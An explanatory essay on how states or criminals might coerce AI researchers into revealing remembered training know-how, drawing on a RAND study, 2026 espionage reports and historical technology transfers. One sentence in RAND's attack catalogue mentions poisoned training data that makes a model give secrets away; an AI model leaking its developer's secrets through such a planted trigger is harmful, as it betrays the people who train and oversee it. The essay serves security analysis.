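# AI researchers' knowledge as a target of coercion: what can be protected when the secret is in someone's memory

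## Why locking files does not protect what researchers know

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, has two kinds of secrets. One is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which fill a very large file. The other is know-how about which data to use and in what order, which settings to choose, and which of many plausible ideas worked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and defines it as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term excludes weights, raw data and general machine-learning knowledge that is already public.

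Stealing a model's weights requires access to a computer, but a thief who wants an insight can go to anyone who knows it well enough to pass it on. A state or criminal group may try threats where money or charm has failed. Security planners took up this problem later than the theft of files. RAND published its framework for guarding weights in 2024 and the counterpart for insights only in July 2026.

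### What a server can hold and what it cannot

Weights are easy to confine because they are bulky and hardly anyone needs a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A person reading out one weight per second would need more than 31,000 years to finish. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the server at one gigabyte a day, copying the file out would take over five years, during which the developer could notice the theft. Staff don't need the file to use the model because they can send requests to the server. RAND's framework for weights requires, from the second of its five grades upward, that weights be kept on servers and never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack.

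Protecting model weights is worth the effort. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that weights condense computing power, data and methods into one object. Anyone who takes the file skips at least hundreds of millions of dollars of work and can run the model without its maker monitoring it.

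An insight can exist in several places at once. A training recipe (the combination of data mixture, settings, schedules and methods used to train a model) may be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. Locking the code and the document does not protect what the developers remember. Some insights, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines, are too large to recite, but others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Participants in their workshop thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

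RAND's catalogue lists 44 attacks a developer has to worry about, most carried over from the study of weights. Six are specific to insights, and five of those depend on a person knowing, saying or showing something: former employees, conversational manipulation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model give secrets away. The twenty specialists RAND consulted ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as their highest concern. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than counts of incidents, and the panel was small, but it included specialists in AI research as well as in security.

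Access control, meaning any measure that controls who may open, copy or move a file or enter a system or room, can protect knowledge only before a researcher learns it. A researcher who could never open a document cannot repeat its contents, but closing an account does not erase what the researcher has already read and understood. The clearest example is a researcher who resigns and takes that knowledge with them. RAND's specialists judged that even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some security expertise, a few days and a budget of up to $1,000, could exploit a former employee.

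### Coercion and the other ways of using a person

Coercion means getting someone to cooperate by threatening to harm them or someone close to them. RAND's catalogue lists it as extortion and counts physical, legal and financial harm, with threats against family members at the extreme end. Legal harm matters because a government with jurisdiction over a researcher, or over the researcher's parents, can make a credible threat without breaking any of its own laws.

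Spies and competitors can get the same knowledge in other ways, which differ in what they require of the researcher and in what evidence an investigator could later find.

| Route | What it requires of the researcher | What it tends to leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Something to lose, and enough fear to outweigh loyalty | The threat itself, known mainly to people with reason to keep quiet |
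| Bribery | Willingness to sell | Money or favours that an auditor can follow |
| Deceptive elicitation | A readiness to talk shop, and no suspicion | Very little; the researcher may never learn that anything passed |
| Planted staff | Nothing from existing researchers beyond ordinary trust in a new colleague | A false or doctored history, contact with a handler, requests for access beyond the job |
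| Ordinary hiring | A wish to change employer | A public job move, a contract, often a nondisclosure agreement |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, adversaries often create their own leverage by persuading someone to take a small improper step that they present as trivial, then revealing that it was a serious or even criminal breach and threatening to report it. The favour has then become coercion, and the victim has their own reason to hide it. Romantic relationships can turn coercive in the same way. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, says that an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets and may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app.

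Coercion is hard for a security team to prevent or detect because the person under threat has legitimate access, so nothing they read looks out of place. They may also be entirely loyal, so vetting for debts, grievances or foreign sympathies can rightly clear them. They can be made to talk in a kitchen or a hotel room, far from any monitored system, where software that flags unusual downloads can't detect the leak. Unlike a bribed researcher, a coerced one may badly want to be rescued, which helps the defender if asking for help looks safer than complying.

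A coerced employee could be told to steal the model weights instead of revealing what they know. The employee would then have to access a guarded machine, perhaps get a second person's approval, and move a large amount of data past any network monitoring. The threat against the employee is the same in both cases, but technical controls can help only against the theft of weights.

### The argument in four premises

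The case for treating researchers' memories as a separate security problem can be set out as follows.

1. Researchers hold valuable knowledge in memory.
2. Access controls act on files, systems and rooms, and not on speech elsewhere.
3. A state or criminal group can coerce some researchers into speaking.
4. What those researchers say would materially help whoever receives it.

If all four premises hold, a developer could have perfect access controls and still lose its methods. To protect them, it would have to limit what each person knows, the opportunities to coerce them, or the value of what they could reveal. These remedies address the premises about memory, coercion and usefulness, respectively. The premise about access controls offers no remedy because it describes what such tools are. A company can extend its controls to employees' lives, for instance by limiting travel, but it is then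 restricting people rather than guarding files.

It is debatable how much of a method a person can carry in memory. Much research skill is tacit knowledge, which its owner cannot fully put into words, and a frightened person describing a training run from memory will leave things out. They may also lie, and a recipient with nothing to compare the account against could spend months of computing time testing false claims. But many claims about training can be tested at small scale, and an interrogator with access to two researchers can compare their accounts. A coerced researcher is still a worse source than a hired one, because the hired researcher stays to work out why the method fails.

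The value of what a researcher reveals under coercion depends on who obtains it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A criminal gang has none of these, though it could sell what it learned to someone who has them. A state with a large AI industry has all three, and an insight may be worth more to it than a weights file, because the insight can improve every model it trains afterwards, while the file is only one model.

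Coercion can work even if the typical researcher would resist it, because only some researchers need to give way. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's calculation of this risk for access to weights. Suppose a chief executive had 50 employees and was 98% sure of each one, allowing for bribery, extortion and ideology. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 98% is an assumption, and the formula treats the employees as independent of one another. A real adversary would look for someone with a secret to hide or a relative in a country where it could threaten them, and its odds with that person would be better than average. For weights, the obvious response is to cut the number of people who can read the file. That is harder with insights, because the people who know the method often need it for their work.

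Coercion may still be uncommon, because threats are risky for whoever makes them. The victim may go to the police, and a state caught threatening foreign engineers faces diplomatic consequences, whereas a job offer costs money and breaks no law. This suggests that an adversary would reserve coercion for the best-kept secrets, which it could not buy or overhear.

### Evidence of pressure on technical workers

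States do compel technical workers to disclose what they know, and the clearest example in the security literature concerns software vulnerabilities. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, and severely penalise sharing them with almost anyone else. Nevo says the government then passes them to its offensive hacking units. This pressure is legal, open and general, unlike a private threat to one engineer, but it shows that a major state has been willing to force experts to share their knowledge, and that it can do so without violence.

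For AI companies the evidence is more recent and less direct. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that includes the case of a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, a US data-analysis company. It also reports that Anthropic, in a filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026, warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. Of everything published in 2026, that warning comes closest to the premise that researchers could be coerced for what they know. It deserves somewhat less weight because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and "pressure" can mean less than a threat.

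Developers have also been spending money on the problem. Ma cites figures, compiled by Reuters from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of the salaries ranged from $200,000 to $500,000. Constantin adds that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles to monitor its own staff. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

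The hiring is good evidence that these companies fear espionage through people. It is much weaker evidence that they fear coercion, since the same staff also deal with fake job applicants, bribed insiders and hackers. The turnstiles and closed buildings are ordinary access controls. They limit who hears a conversation at work but don't affect what a researcher can repeat at home.

Two scandals drew attention to the subject in the autumn of 2026, though neither is a known case of coercion. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using a device, found in an executive conference room, to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Some OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people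 cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia. Free tickets look like a reward, and the reported allegations involve contact and assistance, not threats. If the charge is true, someone wanted to capture speech rather than files, and had to leave a device in the room to do it.

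Encryption and access controls protect files, but researchers also remember their work. A researcher may be able to describe which training methods succeeded, which failed and why, without opening a document. Someone who threatens or blackmails a researcher into talking can therefore get this information without breaching the company's systems, and file access logs will not record the disclosure. A company can limit what each researcher learns in the future, but it cannot revoke access to what they already remember.

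### No confirmed case, and one that is often cited

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI researcher being coerced into disclosing remembered methods. RAND's entry on extortion names none, and the 2026 reports on OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia do not describe one. The premise that researchers can be coerced therefore rests on what states do to other people with useful knowledge, expert opinion and the companies' fears.

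Existing prosecutions mostly concern copied files. The main one is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to court records summarised in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said the pages went to a personal cloud account. The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In 2023, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train its own large models (Business Today, 2026).

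In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network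 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026).

Ding's case has almost nothing in common with coerced speech. Prosecutors said the thefts began while a young Chinese company was courting him, so the motive they described was ambition. The material was far too long to memorise, and taking it left evidence that a court can use, such as page counts, dates and an account in the defendant's name. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment as their example of the risk from former employees, which they consider especially serious because researchers carry insights in their minds, but the case they cite involved uploaded documents.

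Prosecutors can prove that someone copied files far more often than that someone passed on secrets in conversation, because only copying leaves logs. Court cases therefore mostly involve copying, whatever the true proportions are. Developers have also mistaken a lack of visible evidence for a lack of theft. The Washington Times (2024) carried a second-hand account of a security official at a leading AI lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. But a state that had obtained a training method would have little reason to advertise it, and if its models improved, outsiders could not easily tell whether the idea was stolen or came from its own researchers.

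## What a researcher can carry in memory

Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages from Google, far more than anyone could learn by heart. A useful account of how to train a better model can be much shorter. Five pages of plain text come to about 15 kilobytes, and a person could read them aloud in under 20 minutes. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, roughly 130 million times as much.

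Some estimates of what a thief needs are smaller still. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts a developer's defences as broken once an attacker has more than one kilobyte (about 170 words) of the ten most useful kilobytes from the past month. Dean guessed that around 1,000 employees had broad access to such material and could probably reproduce it from memory. (Dean also says the weights are about a million times larger than the secrets, but two terabytes of weights is two billion times one kilobyte.) In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

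Dean's figure comes from a forecast and Amodei's from a request for US government help against espionage, so neither is a measurement. Both were also thinking of short secrets, but much know-how is long. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes up two megabytes. That is a millionth of the size of the weights, but reading it aloud would take about 37 hours and nobody could memorise it. A researcher can carry an insight out in memory only if it can be condensed into something one person can remember and another can rebuild from.

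### RAND's categories and properties

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Pretraining and training-time insights include model designs, training algorithms and ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at answering. Each category includes both tricks that can be explained in a sentence and systems that require a whole code repository, so a security team can infer little from the category alone about what its staff could repeat from memory.

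Their list of properties is more helpful. Four of them affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Complexity and size:** how much information the insight contains, and so whether one person can remember it.
- **Access:** how many people need the insight for their work, and so how many a coercer could choose from.
- **Medium and location:** whether the insight is in code, documents, slides or only in someone's head. In the last case a hacker has nothing to steal, and the people who know it become the only targets.
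- **Observability:** whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. If they can, they have no need to threaten anyone.

Two more properties affect what a thief would gain. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable until others find it, learn it or surpass it.

These properties help explain RAND's finding that value and ease of defence are not strongly correlated. An idea that works in every model is valuable because it is general, and general ideas are often short. RAND based this finding on examples and workshop participants' comments, and did not calculate a correlation coefficient. Still, a few short, valuable insights are enough to create the problem, whatever the overall pattern.

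### Ideas, settings, skill and failures

A researcher's knowledge of a method includes explicit knowledge that they could write down, such as the central idea and the exact settings; tacit skill; and negative knowledge, or what the team tried and found not to work. People remember these three kinds of knowledge differently, and an interrogator would also treat them differently.

**A compact idea** is the easiest thing to remember. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, had 232 people listen to two very short stories and retell them, in some cases several times over a month. People remembered the gist (the brakes failed and the bicycle hit a tree) better than the details (the boy was sitting on the handlebars), and they forgot the details faster. Retelling the stories during the month helped them remember both.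 The participants had heard each story once, for about 26 seconds. A researcher who has worked with a method every day for a year has rehearsed it far more and should remember both its gist and its details better.

Software developers show a similar pattern with their own work. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig questioned 17 experienced developers about systems they had built, without letting them look at the code, and then checked their answers against the systems. The developers thought it most important to remember a system's architecture and the purpose of its code, and what they considered important was related to what they recalled correctly. This is a problem for employers, because the parts a researcher thinks most worth remembering are likely to be the parts a thief wants. However, the sample was small, and most of the systems were also small.

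An expert can pick up a compact idea from one conversation, and the speaker may not even realise that it is a secret. Buck gives a second-hand example in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step, but Buck heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

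**Exact settings** are harder to remember. A large training run needs a learning rate (how far each step changes the weights), a batch size, a schedule for changing both, and proportions for dozens of data sources. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers*, a psychology paper, describes a theory that people remember exact figures only briefly but their rough size for longer. A researcher might therefore remember that a setting was about three in ten thousand but not the next digit.

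A roughly remembered figure is still useful to a recipient. Suppose the recipient has to choose three settings and would otherwise try ten values of each, which makes 1,000 combinations. If the researcher's memory narrows each setting to three plausible values, 27 combinations remain. Data proportions are harder to remember because there are more of them and they don't fall on obvious round numbers. Buck notes that even developers who publish their weights tend to keep their data mixtures secret, but doubts that the mixtures matter much.

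A coercer can also send the researcher back to work to look up what they forgot and report it at a second meeting. Poor memory for numbers therefore protects a company mainly when the coercer gets only one meeting, or when the researcher has already left the company and can't look anything up.

**Tacit skill** is know-how that a person cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the term, wrote that we can know more than we can tell. In AI research, it includes recognising from the shape of a graph that a run is about to fail, or sensing that a disappointing result comes from a bug rather than a bad idea. An interrogator who asked for rules of thumb would get some, but the researcher may not know which cues their own judgement relies on. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how laboratories learned to copy a laser, divided tacit knowledge into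 three types, and a recent experiment applied them to machine learning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an AI agent that tries to recreate the software behind a research paper. To make tacit knowledge measurable, they define it as the decisions the agent cannot get right from the paper alone but can with more help. Relational knowledge is what writers leave out because they expect readers to know earlier work, and the agent recovers it from the code of related papers. Somatic knowledge comes from practice. Here it means whatever the agent learns only by running the code and watching what happens, whereas Collins had bodily skills in mind. Collective knowledge is the habits of a field, which the agent picks up from many papers at once.

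On 40 recent papers, the full system's results differed from the originals by about 10% on average. The team then removed one kind of help at a time and measured the difference again in two of the three fields, recommendation systems and time series.

| Help removed | Gap in recommendation systems | Gap in time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% |
| Analysis of related papers' code | 22% | 25% |
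| Habits of the wider field | 37% | 39% |
| Feedback from trial runs | 50% | 52% |

A researcher's account from memory resembles a paper with the details missing, so these results are relevant to coercion. The agent ended up far from the original when it worked from a written description without trial runs, but with trial runs and public code it recovered most of what the description omitted, without help from anyone who had worked on the original. The recipient of a coerced account could also use trial runs and public code to fill in missing details, and could give much of the work to AI agents. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

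Frontier training leaves less room for trial and error than this experiment did. The agent could run each paper's experiments repeatedly because they were small, and it knew which result it was aiming for. When one attempt takes weeks and thousands of chips, a recipient cannot learn by repetition as easily, and an experienced person's help matters more. Some of the measured loss without trial runs reflects crashes rather than a lack of finer skill, because the scoring counted code that failed to run as a gap of 100%.

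A coercer who wants tacit skill needs the researcher's continuing help. The researcher would have to take regular calls, answer questions about the latest failed run, and perhaps look at the recipient's own graphs. Each contact adds to the risk of discovery, so hiring the researcher would be easier.

**Negative knowledge**, or knowing which ideas failed, is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished model. A list of dead ends is short and records only that each idea failed, so a researcher can remember it much as they would a compact idea. It can save a lot of work. If one of 20 equally promising ideas works, a team testing them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average to find it. If the team already knows that ten of the others fail, the average drops to 5.5.

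Buck gives the example of OpenAI staff, who learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A rival who heard this could have moved money elsewhere without receiving any code.

The reason an idea failed is harder to remember than the fact that it failed. The idea may have been wrong, someone may have made a programming mistake, or the test model may have been too small. A year later, a researcher may remember only that "it didn't help". A researcher can describe dozens of such results in one conversation, but it may take several more conversations to work out which still apply to the recipient's own models.

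### Four insights compared

Real insights combine these kinds of knowledge in different proportions. The attention mechanism lets a model draw on the other words in a passage, according to their relevance, as it processes each word. Researchers introduced attention in 2014, and others built the transformer around it in 2017.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Further training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an adversary who had learned the core techniques before publication could have made every language model it trained afterward more usable.

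A compute-optimal ratio specifies how much data to use for a model of a given size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a word or fragment of a word), so the computing budget C is about 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per weight. Substituting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N². With a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the best choice is therefore a model with about 91 billion weights, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these scaling laws before DeepMind published them.

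The fourth example is a production training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND does not score individual insights, but its definitions suggest the following comparison.

| Property | Attention mechanism | RLHF before publication | Compute-optimal ratio | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A few equations | A few sentences for the idea, much more for the craft | One number and a rule for using it | Tens of thousands of lines |
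| Access | Anyone who works on the model's design | The post-training team and the people who manage the raters | Anyone who plans or budgets a large run | Many engineers, most of whom know only a part |
| Medium and location | Code, drafts, memory | Code, instructions to raters, memory | Charts, planning documents, memory | Mostly code and configuration files |
| Observability | Low: outsiders see better results but not the cause | Partial: users notice better behaviour but not the method | Partial: anyone who learns the model's size and amount of data can work it out | Low |
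| Transferability | Very high | High: useful for any language model | High, though a new design or new data may shift the number | Low: it fits one company's machines and software |
| Shelf life | Long: still in use nine years after the transformer's publication | Long: useful for one generation of models after another | Short as a secret: rivals found it separately | Short: engineers revise it constantly |
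| What one conversation conveys | Nearly everything | The idea, but little of the craft | Everything | The layout, the main design choices and some known failures |

The ratio is the easiest of the four to remember, and an error in it does little harm. If a frightened researcher said 10 tokens per weight instead of 20, the recipient would build a model about 1.4 times too large and train it on about 0.7 times the ideal amount of data, which would waste some computing power but not ruin the run.

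RLHF is a more typical case. Someone could explain the loop over dinner, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training methods usually combine a training recipe with human or model-generated supervision and the tools that make the process repeatable. They add that the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm can affect stability and quality. A recipient who heard only the dinner explanation would know that the method works, which is valuable in itself, but would have to work out the rest by trial and error.

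A recipient with good engineers could rebuild much of the pipeline even though nobody can recite it, because much of any such system is ordinary software. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about three-quarters of the code in the agent's first drafts came from related papers, either directly or with changes. A production pipeline probably contains less public material. The engineers would want a coerced colleague to tell them the overall structure and the few choices that are not obvious. Developers interviewed by Krüger and Hebig rated the overall structure among the most important things to remember.

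### How a recipient can tell true from false

A coerced researcher may lie, misremember, or repeat in good faith something that was never true. RAND's fourth grade of protection, for example, includes "canary traps", misinformation that a company plants among its staff to identify a leaker. The researcher's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. The developers in Krüger and Hebig's study rated their own knowledge lower as the interview went on, which suggests that people start out overrating what they remember.

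Small errors add up when a recipient needs the whole recipe to be right. Suppose a researcher has a 90% chance of remembering each of 20 settings correctly, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A beginner who follows the full recipe will probably fail and won't know which setting to blame. An established developer already has a recipe that works, so it can change one setting at a time, keep whatever helps, and lose only one test to each wrong setting.

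Those tests can be cheap. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the future founders of Anthropic measured how models improved with more computing power and data when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trend would hold for models costing $100 million or more, and Amodei says it did. A recipient could run 10,000 experiments at $10,000 each for the price of one $100 million training run.

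The number of runs the recipient needs depends on the size of the claimed gain. Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results because their starting points are random. Let σ be the typical size of that variation (its standard deviation) and δ the claimed gain. The recipient needs about 8(σ/δ)² runs of each version for the difference between their averages to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. A gain as large as the random variation requires eight runs of each version, or $160,000 in total, and a gain a third as large requires 72 of each, or $1.44 million. A state can afford either, so it can easily expose a large lie about a training method or an honest mistake that matters.

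Small runs are less informative about anything that happens only at scale. Amodei's example concerns a smooth overall trend, but a particular trick can help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Some instabilities appear only in long runs on big models, and faults in coordinating thousands of chips don't appear on eight. Testing post-training methods requires a reasonably capable model, though a recipient can now download one. So a small experiment can confirm most of what a researcher says about attention or the ratio of data to model size, but much less of what they say about keeping a production run from failing.

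Claims that an idea failed are the hardest to check, because the recipient has to run the experiments that the information was supposed to make unnecessary. If the researcher says the idea failed only above a certain size, a small-scale test won't settle the matter. A coerced researcher who wants to mislead can therefore describe a successful method as a failure with unusually little risk. The recipient has little reason to test the method and may never discover the lie unless a second source contradicts the researcher.

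## Past cases of technology carried in people's heads

Engineers have carried valuable technology across borders in memory several times, and historians know roughly how long the recipients took to get it working. Most of these engineers went willingly, so their cases are a better guide to how much technology a person can remember than to how much of it coercion can obtain. The main exception is a group of German rocket specialists whom Soviet troops put on trains in October 1946.

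### Samuel Slater's spinning mill

In the 1780s British mills spun cotton on water-powered frames that Richard Arkwright had designed. To keep the technology at home, the British government banned textile workers from emigrating and prohibited the export of plans of the machines. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, after an apprenticeship of nearly seven years in a Derbyshire mill. Some American state legislatures were offering rewards for Arkwright's design, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago*, so he had a reason to go without being threatened. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America's Cotton Revolution* recounts that he took no documents and relied on his memory of the machines and the process.

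In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had been trying to spin cotton by machine without much success. He owned several spinning jennies and a frame built to the instructions of two Scotsmen who had observed the Arkwright system but had no real experience of running a mill. City Journal reports that the frame worked poorly. Slater wrote to Brown in December 1789 to offer his services. In a reply quoted by the Rhode Island Historical Society, Brown wrote that his firm was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning" and promised Slater all the profits. Their mill opened in December 1790.

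Slater had existing machines and skilled workers to build on, although the popular story has him rebuilding a mill from memory. The historian Gail Fowler Mohanty writes that he used machinists from a local workshop, and that artisans refined machines Brown had acquired in 1788 and 1789. From memory, Slater supplied corrections and a working routine to people who could already make the parts. The Scotsmen who failed had seen the same system and worked for the same buyer, but only Slater had spent years in a mill that ran on it.

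### Gernot Zippe and the gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. In practice, a machine's output rises roughly with the square of its speed (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, Physics Today, 2008), so the hard part is building a rotor that can spin very fast without breaking. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first separated isotopes this way in 1934. The wartime US bomb programme backed his centrifuges, then dropped them in 1944 because they kept breaking down.

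Zippe, an Austrian physicist, worked on the same problem as a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, in a group led by another captive, Max Steenbeck. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) lists the three features that made their machine reliable. The rotor turned on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction. Loose bearings and weak damping let it settle on its own axis of balance. Electromagnetic fields drove it, as in an electric motor. All three can be described in a few sentences, and none was a scientific discovery. R. Scott Kemp, the nuclear policy scholar whose history Wellerstein was reviewing, found that engineers had known most of the necessary solutions since about 1900.

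The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take notes. "I had it in my head," Zippe recalled in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. US officials brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing, then recruited him in 1958 to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) dates his results there to 1958–1960. Copying the machine therefore took at most two years, in a laboratory that had built centrifuges for more than two decades and lacked only a few design choices.

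Zippe's memory covered only a single centrifuge, but an enrichment plant needs many linked in a cascade, so the recipient had to work out for itself how to link them. In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that there was no sign anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges.

The Soviet Union held Zippe captive while he helped invent the centrifuge, but he chose to share the design with the West because he wanted to see it used commercially. He resisted an invitation to join the secret US programme and change his citizenship, since it reminded him of his Soviet years. In 1960 he went to work in European industry, and the United States, like the Soviet Union before it, lost control of the design by letting him leave. The US government moved to classify centrifuge research that year, but Wellerstein points out that this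 bound only scientists in the United States, while the people behind the key advances were Europeans working in Europe.

### The German rocket specialists

The Soviet removal of German rocket engineers is the closest of these cases to coercion. In 1945 Soviet engineers set up institutes in occupied Germany and recruited local specialists to help put the V-2 missile back into production. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move the work and the Germans to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Ivan Serov, who headed the Soviet secret police in Germany, planned to deport them within five days and without notice so they could not run away. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, he had army units and some 2,500 security officers for the task. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes how the military administration supplied railway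 cars, fuel and food while the interior ministry provided guards for the trains.

War on the Rocks reports that the leading specialists travelled with their families in sealed trains and ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake in central Russia. Moving the families made the operation look more like a resettlement than an arrest. It also kept the specialists' spouses and children within Soviet reach.

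An order of 31 August 1946 had already created a branch of the main Soviet rocket institute for the Germans. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the branch was meant to employ them while isolating them from the institute's wider work. The first 73 specialists arrived at the end of 1946 and moved with their families into six wooden apartment buildings. The arrangement protected Soviet secrets, because a German who later went home would know little about Soviet progress. It also made the Germans less useful, because they couldn't help fix problems in the main project that they couldn't see. They could be valuable when they were given access. In the autumn of 1947, when V-2s were veering off course at the Soviet test range, two of the Germans helped find the fault in the guidance system.

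The Soviet-built copy of the V-2 first flew successfully in October 1948. War on the Rocks notes that even assembling a rocket with German help took far longer than the Soviets had hoped. The German engineers also designed several larger missiles, but the Soviet Union built none of them and sent most of the Germans home in the early 1950s. Historians still disagree about how many of the Germans' ideas were used in later Soviet rockets.

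It is unclear from this record how much the Soviets gained from the Germans' memories, because Soviet engineers also had captured rockets, parts and machine tools. They had also worked beside many of the same specialists for a year before the deportation. Force secured several years of labour from people who might otherwise have left for the West. But their captors still did not trust them, and people make less use of what a source knows when they distrust the source.

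### When a description is not enough

Slater and Zippe stayed with their new employers until the machines worked. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines what happens when a recipient has only a description. It traces the spread between laboratories of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

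The laser was not especially complicated, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked there. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved a scientist moving for a longer period. Scientists also told him of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed, much as Brown's Scotsmen had.

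Deliberate concealment explains part of this. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". A coerced researcher could do the same, and an interrogator would find it harder to detect than a lie.

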